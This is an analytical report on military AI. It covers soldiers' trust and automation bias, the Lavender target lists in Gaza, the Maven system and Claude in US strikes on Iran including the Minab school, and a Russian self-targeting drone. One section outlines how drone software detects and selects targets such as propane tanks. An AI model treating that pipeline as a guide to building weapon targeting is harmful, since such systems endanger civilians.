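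The lower rate of automation bias looks more robust, but its cause is unclear. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about decisions in war, and Kahn and colleagues think this probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% correct during practice against the civilians' 52%, which is close to guessing. The difference in automation bias remained after the statistical model adjusted for this. The civilians came from nine countries and had taken the test three years earlier. In the model, background in AI did not predict whether a person followed wrong advice. This fits poorly with the theory of the curve, although the model tested only for a straight-line relationship.

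### Soldiers who discount the machine

The largest recent study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), suggests the opposite of Holbrook's findings. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface of a real AI targeting system and tested how it affected decisions about strikes. Their study, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, included a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

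*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and more detailed information closed it. Shereshevsky reports no sign of automation bias and complains that legal scholars have repeated their fear of it so often that the idea risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. But he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

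The experiments show a preference for human sources, which the study calls algorithm aversion, but the gap in approvals does not show on its own that participants trusted the software too little. If a targeting system makes more mistakes than a good intelligence officer, people are right to approve fewer of its strikes. The preference is still useful to know about, because the participants' job may be to approve what the software proposes.

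The kind of question may explain why Israeli personnel resisted a machine when American students gave in to one. The students in Holbrook's study had to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second, and they knew their memory was shaky. Approving a strike that will kill civilians is a moral decision, and people seem reluctant to take moral advice from software. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study, compared a robot and a human as advisers on ethical decisions in military settings. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others thought the system useful for information but not for advice, and when they followed its recommendations, they gave their own reasons. The studies differed in their participants, tasks and countries, so this explanation is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

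Operators who reject a machine's output can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

An older dispute concerned drones operated by human crews. In a 2017 *Foreign Affairs* article, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported that joint terminal attack controllers and joint fires observers, the soldiers who direct air strikes in support of ground troops, preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones when troops were under fire. They called this the "warm fuzzy" problem. Lushenko (2024) recounts in *Trust but verify* that others, especially drone operators, contested the findings.

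The operators had their reputation to defend, but they also knew what their aircraft could do, and a preference among the people on the ground can't show which aircraft protects them better. That preference may have been disuse or good judgment about a distant crew. Either way, it is weak evidence about trust in algorithms, since a person flew the drone and released its weapons. It does suggest that soldiers become less willing to depend on a system as their own danger rises, and no laboratory study can reproduce that danger.

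### What American officers say they would trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose students the American military draws its generals and admirals. Nearly 100 gave usable responses. Each read about an imaginary war against a powerful enemy, in which US forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. They did this nine times, with the technology's features drawn at random each time, which produced over 800 ratings. Because the features varied independently, this design, called a conjoint experiment, allowed Lushenko to estimate each feature's average effect on trust.

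Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.

| Feature | What varied | Effect on stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate, substantial or maximum | 0.59, 0.62 and 0.70 |
| Purpose | Strikes or non-lethal tasks | About 0.07 higher for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and 0.05 higher for protection |
| Autonomy | Some human control or none | Higher with some human control; a sharp fall for autonomous strikes |
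| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 upwards | Higher when fewer civilians died |
| Friendly troops saved | From 0–2 upwards | Higher when the system saved more |
| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium or high | Higher when the contribution was larger |
| Regulation | None, domestic or international | Highest under international rules |
| Platform | Ground, air or space | The expected preference for ground systems is not among the main findings |
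| Other users | Adversaries, allies or partners | The expected rise when adversaries use AI is not among the main findings |

The effects are modest. Going from moderate to maximum precision adds 0.11 to the trust rating, less than half a step on the original five-point scale. The advantage of protective systems over strikes (0.05) is statistically weak. Although Lushenko's 2024 article presents the officers as sceptical, their average rating for the least precise systems was 0.59, slightly on the trusting side of neutral.

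Some officers explained their ratings. One wanted "precision above 95%" from strike systems that leave no human to hold accountable. Even at that level, most of the targets could be wrong in a place full of civilians, as with the missile battery's false alarms. Another officer was willing to accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, though the rule of proportionality sets no such ratio.

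Lushenko defines trust as expected performance and deliberately leaves legitimacy out, but the officers seem to have rated something wider, closer to whether they would be comfortable with their own military using the weapon. The finding on international regulation suggests this, because neither an international rule nor a non-lethal mission makes a weapon more accurate. The ratings are still useful, but they are a poor guide to whether an officer would believe a particular alarm.

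It is also somewhat unclear which technology the officers had in mind. Lushenko's 2024 article uses the survey as evidence about partnership with machines on the battlefield, while the 2026 article uses what appears to be the same survey as evidence about AI in strategic decisions. The scenario mentions precision, casualties and platforms, which fit a weapon much better than an AI that advises on strategy. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply the same considerations at every level, but the survey didn't test that.

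In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. They were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when the systems contributed most to the mission. If the cadets keep those attitudes in service, the people who work most closely with the systems will be more inclined to tolerate false positives. Neither sample represents the American military as a whole, as Lushenko acknowledges for the officers, and both surveys are almost three years old.

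### Questionnaires, conduct and bodily signals

These studies all concern trust but measure different things. The simplest method is a questionnaire. Lushenko used a single rating, Horowitz and Kahn used seven statements about AI in general, and Holbrook and colleagues had people rate the robot on scales between opposites such as "incompetent" and "competent". Questionnaires are cheap, and they are the only one of these methods that reveals people's reasons. But the answers can be a poor guide to behavior. On a scale from 0 to 1, the West Point cadets scored 0.61 for trust in AI and the young civilians 0.59, a negligible difference, yet the two groups behaved very differently when the AI was wrong.

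The wording of trust questionnaires matters too. The review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) quotes a typical item about a system that recommends products: "I trust in the information that I receive" from it. A soldier might say the same of a weapon's sensors and still doubt that the weapon would hold its fire near a school. Because a single score would hide distinctions that an operator needs to make, a questionnaire about armed systems has to ask separately whether the weapon will find the target, whether it will avoid attacking other people, whether anyone can stop it, and whether it might attack its own side.

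Researchers can also watch what people do. In the experiments behind *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), a robot entered possibly dangerous buildings on a simulated reconnaissance mission and advised a human partner whether to put on protective gear. Its sensor readings followed a fixed script of right and wrong results, so any difference in outcome came from the partners' choices to follow or ignore its advice. This method measures reliance and avoids the problem of people claiming to be more careful than they are. The results need careful interpretation, because someone may follow advice out of haste or obedience, or because they had already reached the same conclusion. The inflated aversion figure from West Point shows how easily researchers can miss that last possibility.

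In the newest approach, researchers try to detect trust from brain activity and other bodily signals together with behaviour, as in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025). This appeals to the military because operators can't fill in a questionnaire during a missile attack. But a racing heart may be caused by distrust of the machine, fear of the missile or caffeine, so researchers still need the other two methods to interpret the signal.

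### From the screen to the weapon

Real danger could increase or decrease reliance on AI. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stress makes people more likely to treat a machine as a teammate and so to trust it, and Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which time pressure increased automation bias. The *Vincennes* crew were under both stress and time pressure but did the opposite. Field studies could help settle this, but according to the 2023 review they are difficult to carry out in high-risk settings, so researchers use simulations.

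The experiments were also short. A cadet at West Point spent about 12 minutes on the survey, while a crew may use a system for months, and its past performance changes how they treat it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI, concludes that trust drops quickly after a failure and recovers slowly. A crew's reliance might therefore rise over months of good performance and then drop sharply after one bad shot, which a single session would not show.

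A more serious gap for autonomous weapons is that the experiments on advice all put a human in the loop, who received a recommendation and then decided. The supervisor of a weapon that fires by itself has to notice a problem and intervene without being asked, and the typical mistake is to do nothing. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not detect such errors. The low rate of automation bias among West Point cadets is encouraging for software that proposes targets, but we can infer very little from it about how well the same cadets would supervise a Patriot in automatic mode.

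The participants also had no commander telling them what to believe. Kahn and colleagues accept that standing procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault would lie higher in the chain of command. The army's training of its Patriot crews before 2003 comes close to being such a case.

The Israeli study suggests that showing soldiers the information behind an opaque system's recommendations makes them less averse to the system and more thoughtful in evaluating its advice. But getting soldiers to accept more advice is an improvement only when the advice is good, and Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple, or too demanding to follow, made misplaced trust more likely. A trial of such explanations would have to include wrong recommendations with plausible explanations and count how many the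 soldiers caught.

Holbrook and colleagues prefer measures that make people think harder, such as requiring them to deliberate before the advice arrives or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But the Holbrook team's own results give some reason for doubt. Participants had unlimited time to reach a first judgment and had to commit to it before receiving the robot's advice, yet they still abandoned that judgment in most of the cases where the robot disagreed. Showing advice only on request may work better, at least for operators who have time to decide whether to ask.

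## Target lists made by software in Gaza and Iran

The software that Israel used in Gaza and the United States used in Iran proposes targets, and a person approves each strike, so it is decision support rather than an autonomous weapon. Before an officer looks at any name or set of coordinates, a commander has to decide how often the list may be wrong and how much checking it will get. The experiments on advice left out this choice. An army that fields an autonomous weapon makes the same choice, but has nobody in place to catch the errors afterwards.

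### How Lavender made its list

Lavender is an Israeli program that marks people in Gaza as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham published jointly with its sister outlet, Local Call, made the program public in April 2024. Most of what outsiders know about the army's use of it comes from the investigation's six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. All had served in the war and, by Abraham's account, had worked with such software first-hand. The Guardian also ran the story, but its report is not independent confirmation because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper, as Fortune (2024) notes.

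According to the officers, the program was trained on data about known militants and then scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants too. Somebody has to choose the score at which a person goes on the list. A lower cut-off includes more militants, but also more people who merely resemble them in the data. +972 Magazine reported that in the first weeks of the war the list included as many as 37,000 people, and that the army considered them and their homes for possible air strikes.

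The army wanted a long list of targets, and an intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said that superiors "were always pressuring us, to provide more targets". In 2021, before the war, a "Brigadier General Y.S." published a book that called for a machine to generate thousands of potential targets. +972 identified him as the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200. In a passage that Progressive Hub reprints, he complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

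After intelligence staff checked a random sample of Lavender's output and concluded that it was 90% accurate, the army approved its extensive use. The officers said that from then on nobody had to find out why the program had picked a person or look at the raw intelligence. One described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man (reproduced in Longreads, 2024).

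That check would catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake, but it would miss many of the mistakes that happen when a phone passes to someone else, such as from a militant to his brother. The same officer, whom +972 calls "B.", described phones that had changed hands as the main source of mistakes, according to Common Dreams.

The officers also said the army set limits in advance on how many bystanders a strike could kill. Sumability's *Israel's AI-powered targeting system under scrutiny over civilian deaths in Gaza* gives the limit as 20 civilians for each junior militant, but it is a weak source because it is an automated digest of the Guardian's reporting. Many of these strikes hit homes. Abraham told Democracy Now! about a second program, "Where's Daddy?", which tracked people on the list so that the army could attack them at night, when they were with their families.

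### What a 10% error rate means

Ten per cent of 37,000 gives an estimate of 3,700 people mislabelled by the program. It is not an estimate of how many people were killed by mistake, because not everyone on the list was attacked and the check that a target was male may have removed some of the errors.

The estimate is also uncertain. Available accounts of the check do not give the sample size. If the sample held 300 names, chance alone would leave the true error rate anywhere from about 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. A bigger problem is that the staff who did the check did not know for certain who was a militant. They could only compare the program's answers with other intelligence, so "90% accurate" probably means that they agreed with the program nine times out of ten. If the program and the other intelligence had both relied on the same outdated phone record, the staff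 would have counted a mistake as a success. The figure would also no longer apply if someone lowered the cut-off.

The false positive rate is the share of all non-militants who are wrongly listed, so it is much lower than the list's 10% error rate. Gaza has around two million people, so 3,700 mistakes would give a false positive rate below 0.2%. A supplier could truthfully say that the program keeps more than 99.8% of civilians off the list, even though one in ten names on it would be wrong. The missile battery's false alarms arose in the same way.

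The reported limit on civilian deaths may have mattered more than the error rate. In ten strikes at that limit, commanders would have accepted up to 200 bystander deaths, while the program would have picked the wrong person once. A perfect list would have spared that person and the people around him, but the other nine strikes could still have killed 180 bystanders. The mistaken strike is the hardest to defend, though, because there was no militant and therefore no military advantage to weigh against the deaths. A fixed limit also fits badly with proportionality, which requires officers to judge each strike separately. The limit might restrain them, but if they treat it as an allowance, they no longer make that judgment.

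The law of war does not set a limit on the percentage of targets that may be wrong. A commander could reasonably compare the program with the analysts it replaces, but there seems to be no public figure for how often Israeli analysts make the same mistake. Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on how the list is used. A rate of 10% is quite good if analysts then investigate every name, but if an officer approves an air strike after 20 seconds, it means that the army expects to attack the wrong person in about one strike in ten.

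### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) maintain that Lavender is a tool for investigation. In a written response to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any artificial intelligence that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said that the result was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It wrote that its directives require analysts to verify every target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each one. It rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. UPI (2024) reported that a few days after the investigation appeared, a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended using Lavender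 to collect and analyse information before operations.

Parts of the army's response are compatible with the officers' account, since the officers described actual practice, which can differ from what a directive tells analysts to do. But the officers also said that the army itself had waived the checks, which contradicts the response. The scoring also contradicts it, because a program that rates how likely people are to be militants is, even if the army calls it something else, predicting whether they are militants.

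The response contains no figures for accuracy, the length of the list or the time spent on each approval to compare with the officers' numbers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but acknowledges that nobody can fully test the reports without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the army used in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The army has acknowledged that Lavender exists and that its analysts use it, but the figures of 37,000 names, 90% accuracy and 20 seconds per approval remain allegations by officers who say they were there.

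### Maven and Claude in the strikes on Iran

American officials have been more open about which software they used against Iran. The war began on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said AI tools could cut work that once took hours or even days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, RTÉ reported.

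The American data company Palantir builds Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the process. Image-recognition software finds a possible target in satellite or drone footage and draws a yellow box around it. The user selects the box, and Maven ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. In 2024 Centcom's version drew on 179 data sources.

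Maven also included Anthropic's language model Claude, which the Pentagon was trying to remove because of a contract dispute. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Centcom used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Washington Post reported, according to The Decoder, that Maven with Claude inside it suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them. Exactly what Claude did is uncertain because the reports do not separate its contribution from that of the other software.

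The Pentagon has not published an error rate for these lists. The closest figures are older ones from the Pentagon, which Bloomberg reported in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy was less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures may not reflect the accuracy of the lists, because the software has changed since then and recognising a vehicle in a picture is a different task from knowing who uses a building.

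CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. At the same error rate, ten times as many strikes produce ten times as many mistakes, so the rate would have to fall by 90% to keep the number of mistakes the same. Vision of Humanity cites a Centcom count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces by 9 April. The error rate is not known, but if it were 1%, more than 130 of those targets would have been wrong.

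### The school in Minab

One target on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of how the school got on the target list is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times and based largely on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

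The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

The rest of this account comes from the officials. Some American analysts had noticed the changes, and one recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The database entry went into Maven with the other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare such lists, but Maven cut much of the work to several minutes. Nobody from the teams that work to reduce civilian harm reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90%, and Centcom's had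 shrunk from ten people to one.

The officials also said that some Centcom staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, the staff's trust lacked what Lee and See call specificity, because Maven was good at combining and sorting information and the staff assumed it also checked whether the information was still true.

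An earlier report, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew on other sources and rejected the initial rush to blame AI. Tech Policy Press likewise argues that the fault lay in the data. Neither really conflicts with the later account, because a wrong database entry would also mislead an analyst using a paper map, and expecting software to correct it is a human error. The remedies differ, though. A better database would have kept the school off the target list, but people would still have needed to learn what Maven does not check.

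The evidence for AI's part in the deaths is much weaker than the evidence for the outdated record, because it consists of anonymous descriptions of a report that the Pentagon has not released. In March, Centcom declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played any role, and no public evidence connects Claude to the choice of the school. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had violated the rule of precautions, which requires doing "everything feasible to verify" a target. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, senior officials want to withhold the inquiry's report until after the elections at the earliest.

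### When approval stops being control

Critics of these systems argue that hurried approval makes human control nominal. An officer controls a strike if they could discover that the proposal is wrong and would then stop it. Discovering an error takes time and information from outside the proposal, and the officers who described Lavender had neither. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve the entire list of 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Without this check, the army would attack nearly the same people, plus any women the officer would have removed from the list. In Holbrook's experiments, people often gave up a judgment they had already formed, and an officer who has never formed one has even less reason to object.

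More approvals do not necessarily solve this. American targets normally pass through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Each of them can reasonably assume that someone earlier has confirmed what the building is, and at Minab some people apparently assumed the software had.

Defenders, including CSIS, reply that such tools can speed up targeting without making it less careful. Figures from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, support this argument. He said that his people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On a ten-hour task, software that did all the collecting could save more than nine hours without reducing the 18 minutes spent on analysis. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq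 war.

People also make mistakes in slower operations. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians because the military had misidentified the target. Software can also add checks. Since Minab, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some.

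Commanders decide whether to spend the time these tools save on checking targets or on producing more of them, and in both wars they reportedly wanted more targets. The haste was also partly a matter of staffing. A hundred analysts could have spent half an hour on every name on Lavender's list in about 23 eight-hour days, though it is hard to find a hundred trained analysts in the middle of a war. The exercises measured how much a small cell could do, but the published result does not include how many of its targets were wrong.

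Palantir's new check could make the problem worse if staff conclude that Maven now catches every bad entry. Before relying on it, they would need to know how many it misses. An army could measure this by adding known civilian sites to practice lists, having officers review the lists under the time pressure of a real campaign, and counting how many of the sites the software flags and how many the officers reject. If the officers approve nearly all the sites that the software misses, their review adds little protection against its errors.

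## The Zaporizhzhia drone strike of July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine about 14 kilometres from the front. Ukrainian investigators say the drone picked its final target by itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon. If they are right, nobody had a chance to check the target before the drone struck, unlike in the attack on the school in Minab, where an officer could have rechecked what the building was before anyone fired.

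### What the operators chose and what the drone chose

Kramer (2026) reported the strike for The New York Times on 24 August in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced Russian type that resembles a model aeroplane. Its operators programmed it to fly to a particular gas station. Once it was close, its onboard software was to find the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise.

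The drone never reached the tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

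Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the Times report, adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent out radio signals. Ukrainian air defence experts said that Russia had begun test flights of AI-guided Molniyas in May, a few months after it started testing self-targeting on another fixed-wing drone, the V2U. In Zaporizhzhia, local officials said, the tests had aimed at pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, and at military recruitment centres. Nobody quoted in the report knew why. (A gas station is at least a convenient test, because it stays put and looks distinctive from the air.)

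The three people died because of a flying error. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the software mistook a person for a tank, and a drone with perfect recognition could have hit the same wall. If the drone had reached the propane, the explosion might well have killed more people. A pilot watching a video feed might have avoided the building, or seen the people and turned away. But pilots also crash drones, and the Russian air strikes that had already killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians mostly hit targets that people had chosen.

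### The evidence for autonomy

Nearly all the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. Kramer relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Kramer also spoke to Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, and to the American chip company Nvidia.

The investigators' first clue was that the drones had cameras but no antennas, so nobody was steering them by radio. Some pilots steer through a fibre-optic cable instead, but investigators would hardly have overlooked a reel of cable in an intact drone. The missing antennas do not prove that the drones chose their own targets, because a drone might also follow a stored route. The Times report, as relayed by Antena 3, acknowledges this possibility but argues that such a drone would not need the Nvidia computer that investigators found inside.

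The hardware alone doesn't establish that answer. The computer is a Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software, but a drone can use such software just to navigate. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes how the V2U compares its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, so that it depends less on satellite navigation. Ukrainian officials found terrain images on the Zaporizhzhia module too. A Jetson Orin and no antenna would therefore also fit a drone that navigates by sight to a map point somebody chose in advance.

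Other weapons carry the same kind of hardware. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reported that one of Russia's Shahed attack drones contained an Nvidia Jetson computer, but said only that it was "believed to enable" functions such as target recognition. In August, according to The Insider, Ukrainian military intelligence reported a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile. Determining what a weapon did requires examining its software, because the module only establishes what the weapon could do.

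The best evidence is therefore the code. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the module was not encrypted, so they could read the types of object the drone was meant to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If they read it correctly, the drone had no obvious use for that list unless it was going to look for such objects itself.

Outsiders have confirmed much less. Officials showed reporters the debris of two drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. The Ukrainian investigators say they examined the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that this wreckage does not appear in the Times article. Meduza also notes that before 6 July Ukraine had found similar wreckage with a camera and a small computer but no antenna. That makes it less likely that officials invented the explanation after the deaths.

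Three days after the strike, Euromaidan Press's *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reported that an intercepted AI Molniya carried a separate circuit to blow it up if anyone opened the top cover. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, thought this was meant to keep people from examining the drone. Engineers who went to that trouble might have been expected to encrypt the software as well, but experimental designs often have gaps, and the circuit may have been their whole plan for keeping the software secret.

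Independent specialists could resolve much of the uncertainty by running the recovered software on footage of several gas stations and recording what it selects. On present evidence, the drone could probably select its own target, but it is less certain that it had done so on 6 July, because it may have hit the wall before a tank came into its camera's view.

Bondar's claims are fairly careful. She told Kramer that the module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. This is a weaker claim than saying that this drone chose its target. She also called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* summarises an earlier analysis in which she says that the technology does not amount to full autonomy at every stage of an operation.

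Others made stronger claims about the strike. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, wrote that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, called it the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. If mines count as autonomous weapons, as they do for Al Qubaisi, both claims are wrong, because these firsts happened generations ago. Even on a narrower definition, earlier cases may have gone unnoticed, because a drone that detonates as intended leaves little for investigators to examine.

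### How a drone recognises a propane tank

The general method of recognising objects in camera images is well known, though the Molniya's software may differ in detail.

1. Developers collect thousands of pictures, draw a box around each object of interest and label it, for example "propane tank". They can also generate pictures in a simulator. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone was a preprogrammed tool whose training took place in virtual reality.
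2. A training program runs the pictures through a neural network, compares the network's boxes and labels with the correct ones, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, to reduce the error. It repeats this many times.
3. The developers copy the finished network onto the drone's computer and set a threshold, such as 0.6.
4. In flight, the camera takes several pictures a second. For each picture the network produces a set of boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1.
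5. The software discards boxes that score below the threshold and follows the others from one picture to the next. It then selects one by a fixed rule, for instance the highest score.
6. The flight controller steers to keep that box in the centre of the picture until the drone hits the object.

The drone "chooses" its target in the fifth step. A score of 0.9 means that a patch of the picture closely resembles the training pictures with that label. It can be read as a 90% chance that the label is right only if somebody has checked the scores against real results in similar conditions. The drone also needs separate software or a well-planned flight path to avoid walls, because none of these steps does that.

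Training in a simulator is cheap and safe, but simulated tanks are usually cleaner and better lit than real ones. A network that does very well on simulated pictures may therefore do noticeably worse over a real city. Its developers will not know how much worse until they test it there, and Russia seems to have run some of those tests over Zaporizhzhia.

### Why recognising the tank does not make it a lawful target

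Suppose the software works perfectly and marks only propane tanks. Under the law of war, an object is a military target if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A propane tank at a city gas station normally meets neither condition. It might meet both if an army were filling its vehicles there, even though it would look the same.

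Military supplies can also look civilian. Russian forces have moved diesel in repainted milk tankers and stored supplies at civilian gas stations, according to The Insider's *Russian forces hide fuel in milk tankers and jam Starlink*, which relays a Reuters report. A Ukrainian drone trained to recognise milk tankers could label one of these vehicles correctly and still be unable to detect the military fuel inside. If the drone's developers added milk tankers to its target list, it would also attack tankers carrying milk.

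Even when a tank is a lawful target, the attacker has to consider who is near it. Some researchers have tried to write judgments like this into software, but a list of object types does not include such judgments.

Moffett accepts that the three civilians were not the target, but argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. The argument depends on the word "all". A commander might have a defence if they had good intelligence that this station was supplying an army unit and had weighed the danger to people nearby, but would not if they sent the drone merely because the station had propane tanks. In either case, the people who programmed the route decided to attack the station.

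### False alarms among a thousand objects

Real software also makes mistakes, and as with the missile battery's false alarms, how much they matter depends on how many civilian objects are nearby. In an invented example, a drone flies over 1,000 objects on the outskirts of a city, 20 of them military. Its software correctly marks 95% of the military objects, or 19, but its 5% false positive rate means it also marks 49 of the 980 civilian objects. Only 19 of the 68 marked objects, or 28%, are military.

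The table keeps the same software, or a degraded version of it, and changes the conditions. All the numbers are again invented.

| Conditions | Military objects | Share of them found | False positive rate | Objects marked | Military share of those marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City outskirts | 20 of 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 68 | 28% |
| Supply road near the front | 500 of 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 500 | 95% |
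| Outskirts in snow or smoke | 20 of 1,000 | 75% | 10% | 113 | 13% |
| Outskirts, with paint that disguises vehicles | 20 of 1,000 | 50% | 5% | 59 | 17% |
| Outskirts, with 40 decoys added | 20 of 1,040 | 95% | 5%, but 95% for decoys | 106 | 18% |
| Wrong district, after jamming | 0 of 1,000 | none to find | 5% | 50 | 0% |

The supply road changes only the mix of objects, while snow and smoke make the software perform worse because the camera's pictures look less like the training pictures.

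Both armies have reason to cause such errors on purpose. Russian crews have painted vehicles in bold patterns like those on First World War warships. Chapple reports in *Zebra Trucks* that the paint may hide them from Ukrainian drones, but that AI experts expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly, presumably because the other side soon adds photographs of striped trucks to its training data. In Zaporizhzhia, people can disguise the propane tanks themselves, and Tom's Hardware mentions putting plastic sheeting around them to disrupt recognition.

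Decoys work differently, because the software recognises them as targets. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reports that Russian troops have put mannequins in uniform beside mock machine guns along roads in occupied territory, but that there is no reliable data on whether this works. A drone that attacks a mannequin wastes its warhead and may harm nobody, so the 18% in the table overstates the danger to civilians. An attack on a decoy next to a house would still endanger them.

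Jamming blocks satellite navigation but does not affect the camera. A drone that loses its position may start searching in the wrong place, and if there is nothing military there, every object it marks as a target is a mistake. Jamming may also cut the drone's link to anyone who could have noticed the error.

Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. Suppose a stricter setting in the first example finds only 80% of the military objects but cuts the false positive rate to 0.5%. The software would then mark about 21 objects, of which 16, or roughly 77%, would be military. It would also miss four of the 20 military objects, the same kind of trade-off as in choosing the cut-off score for Lavender's list.

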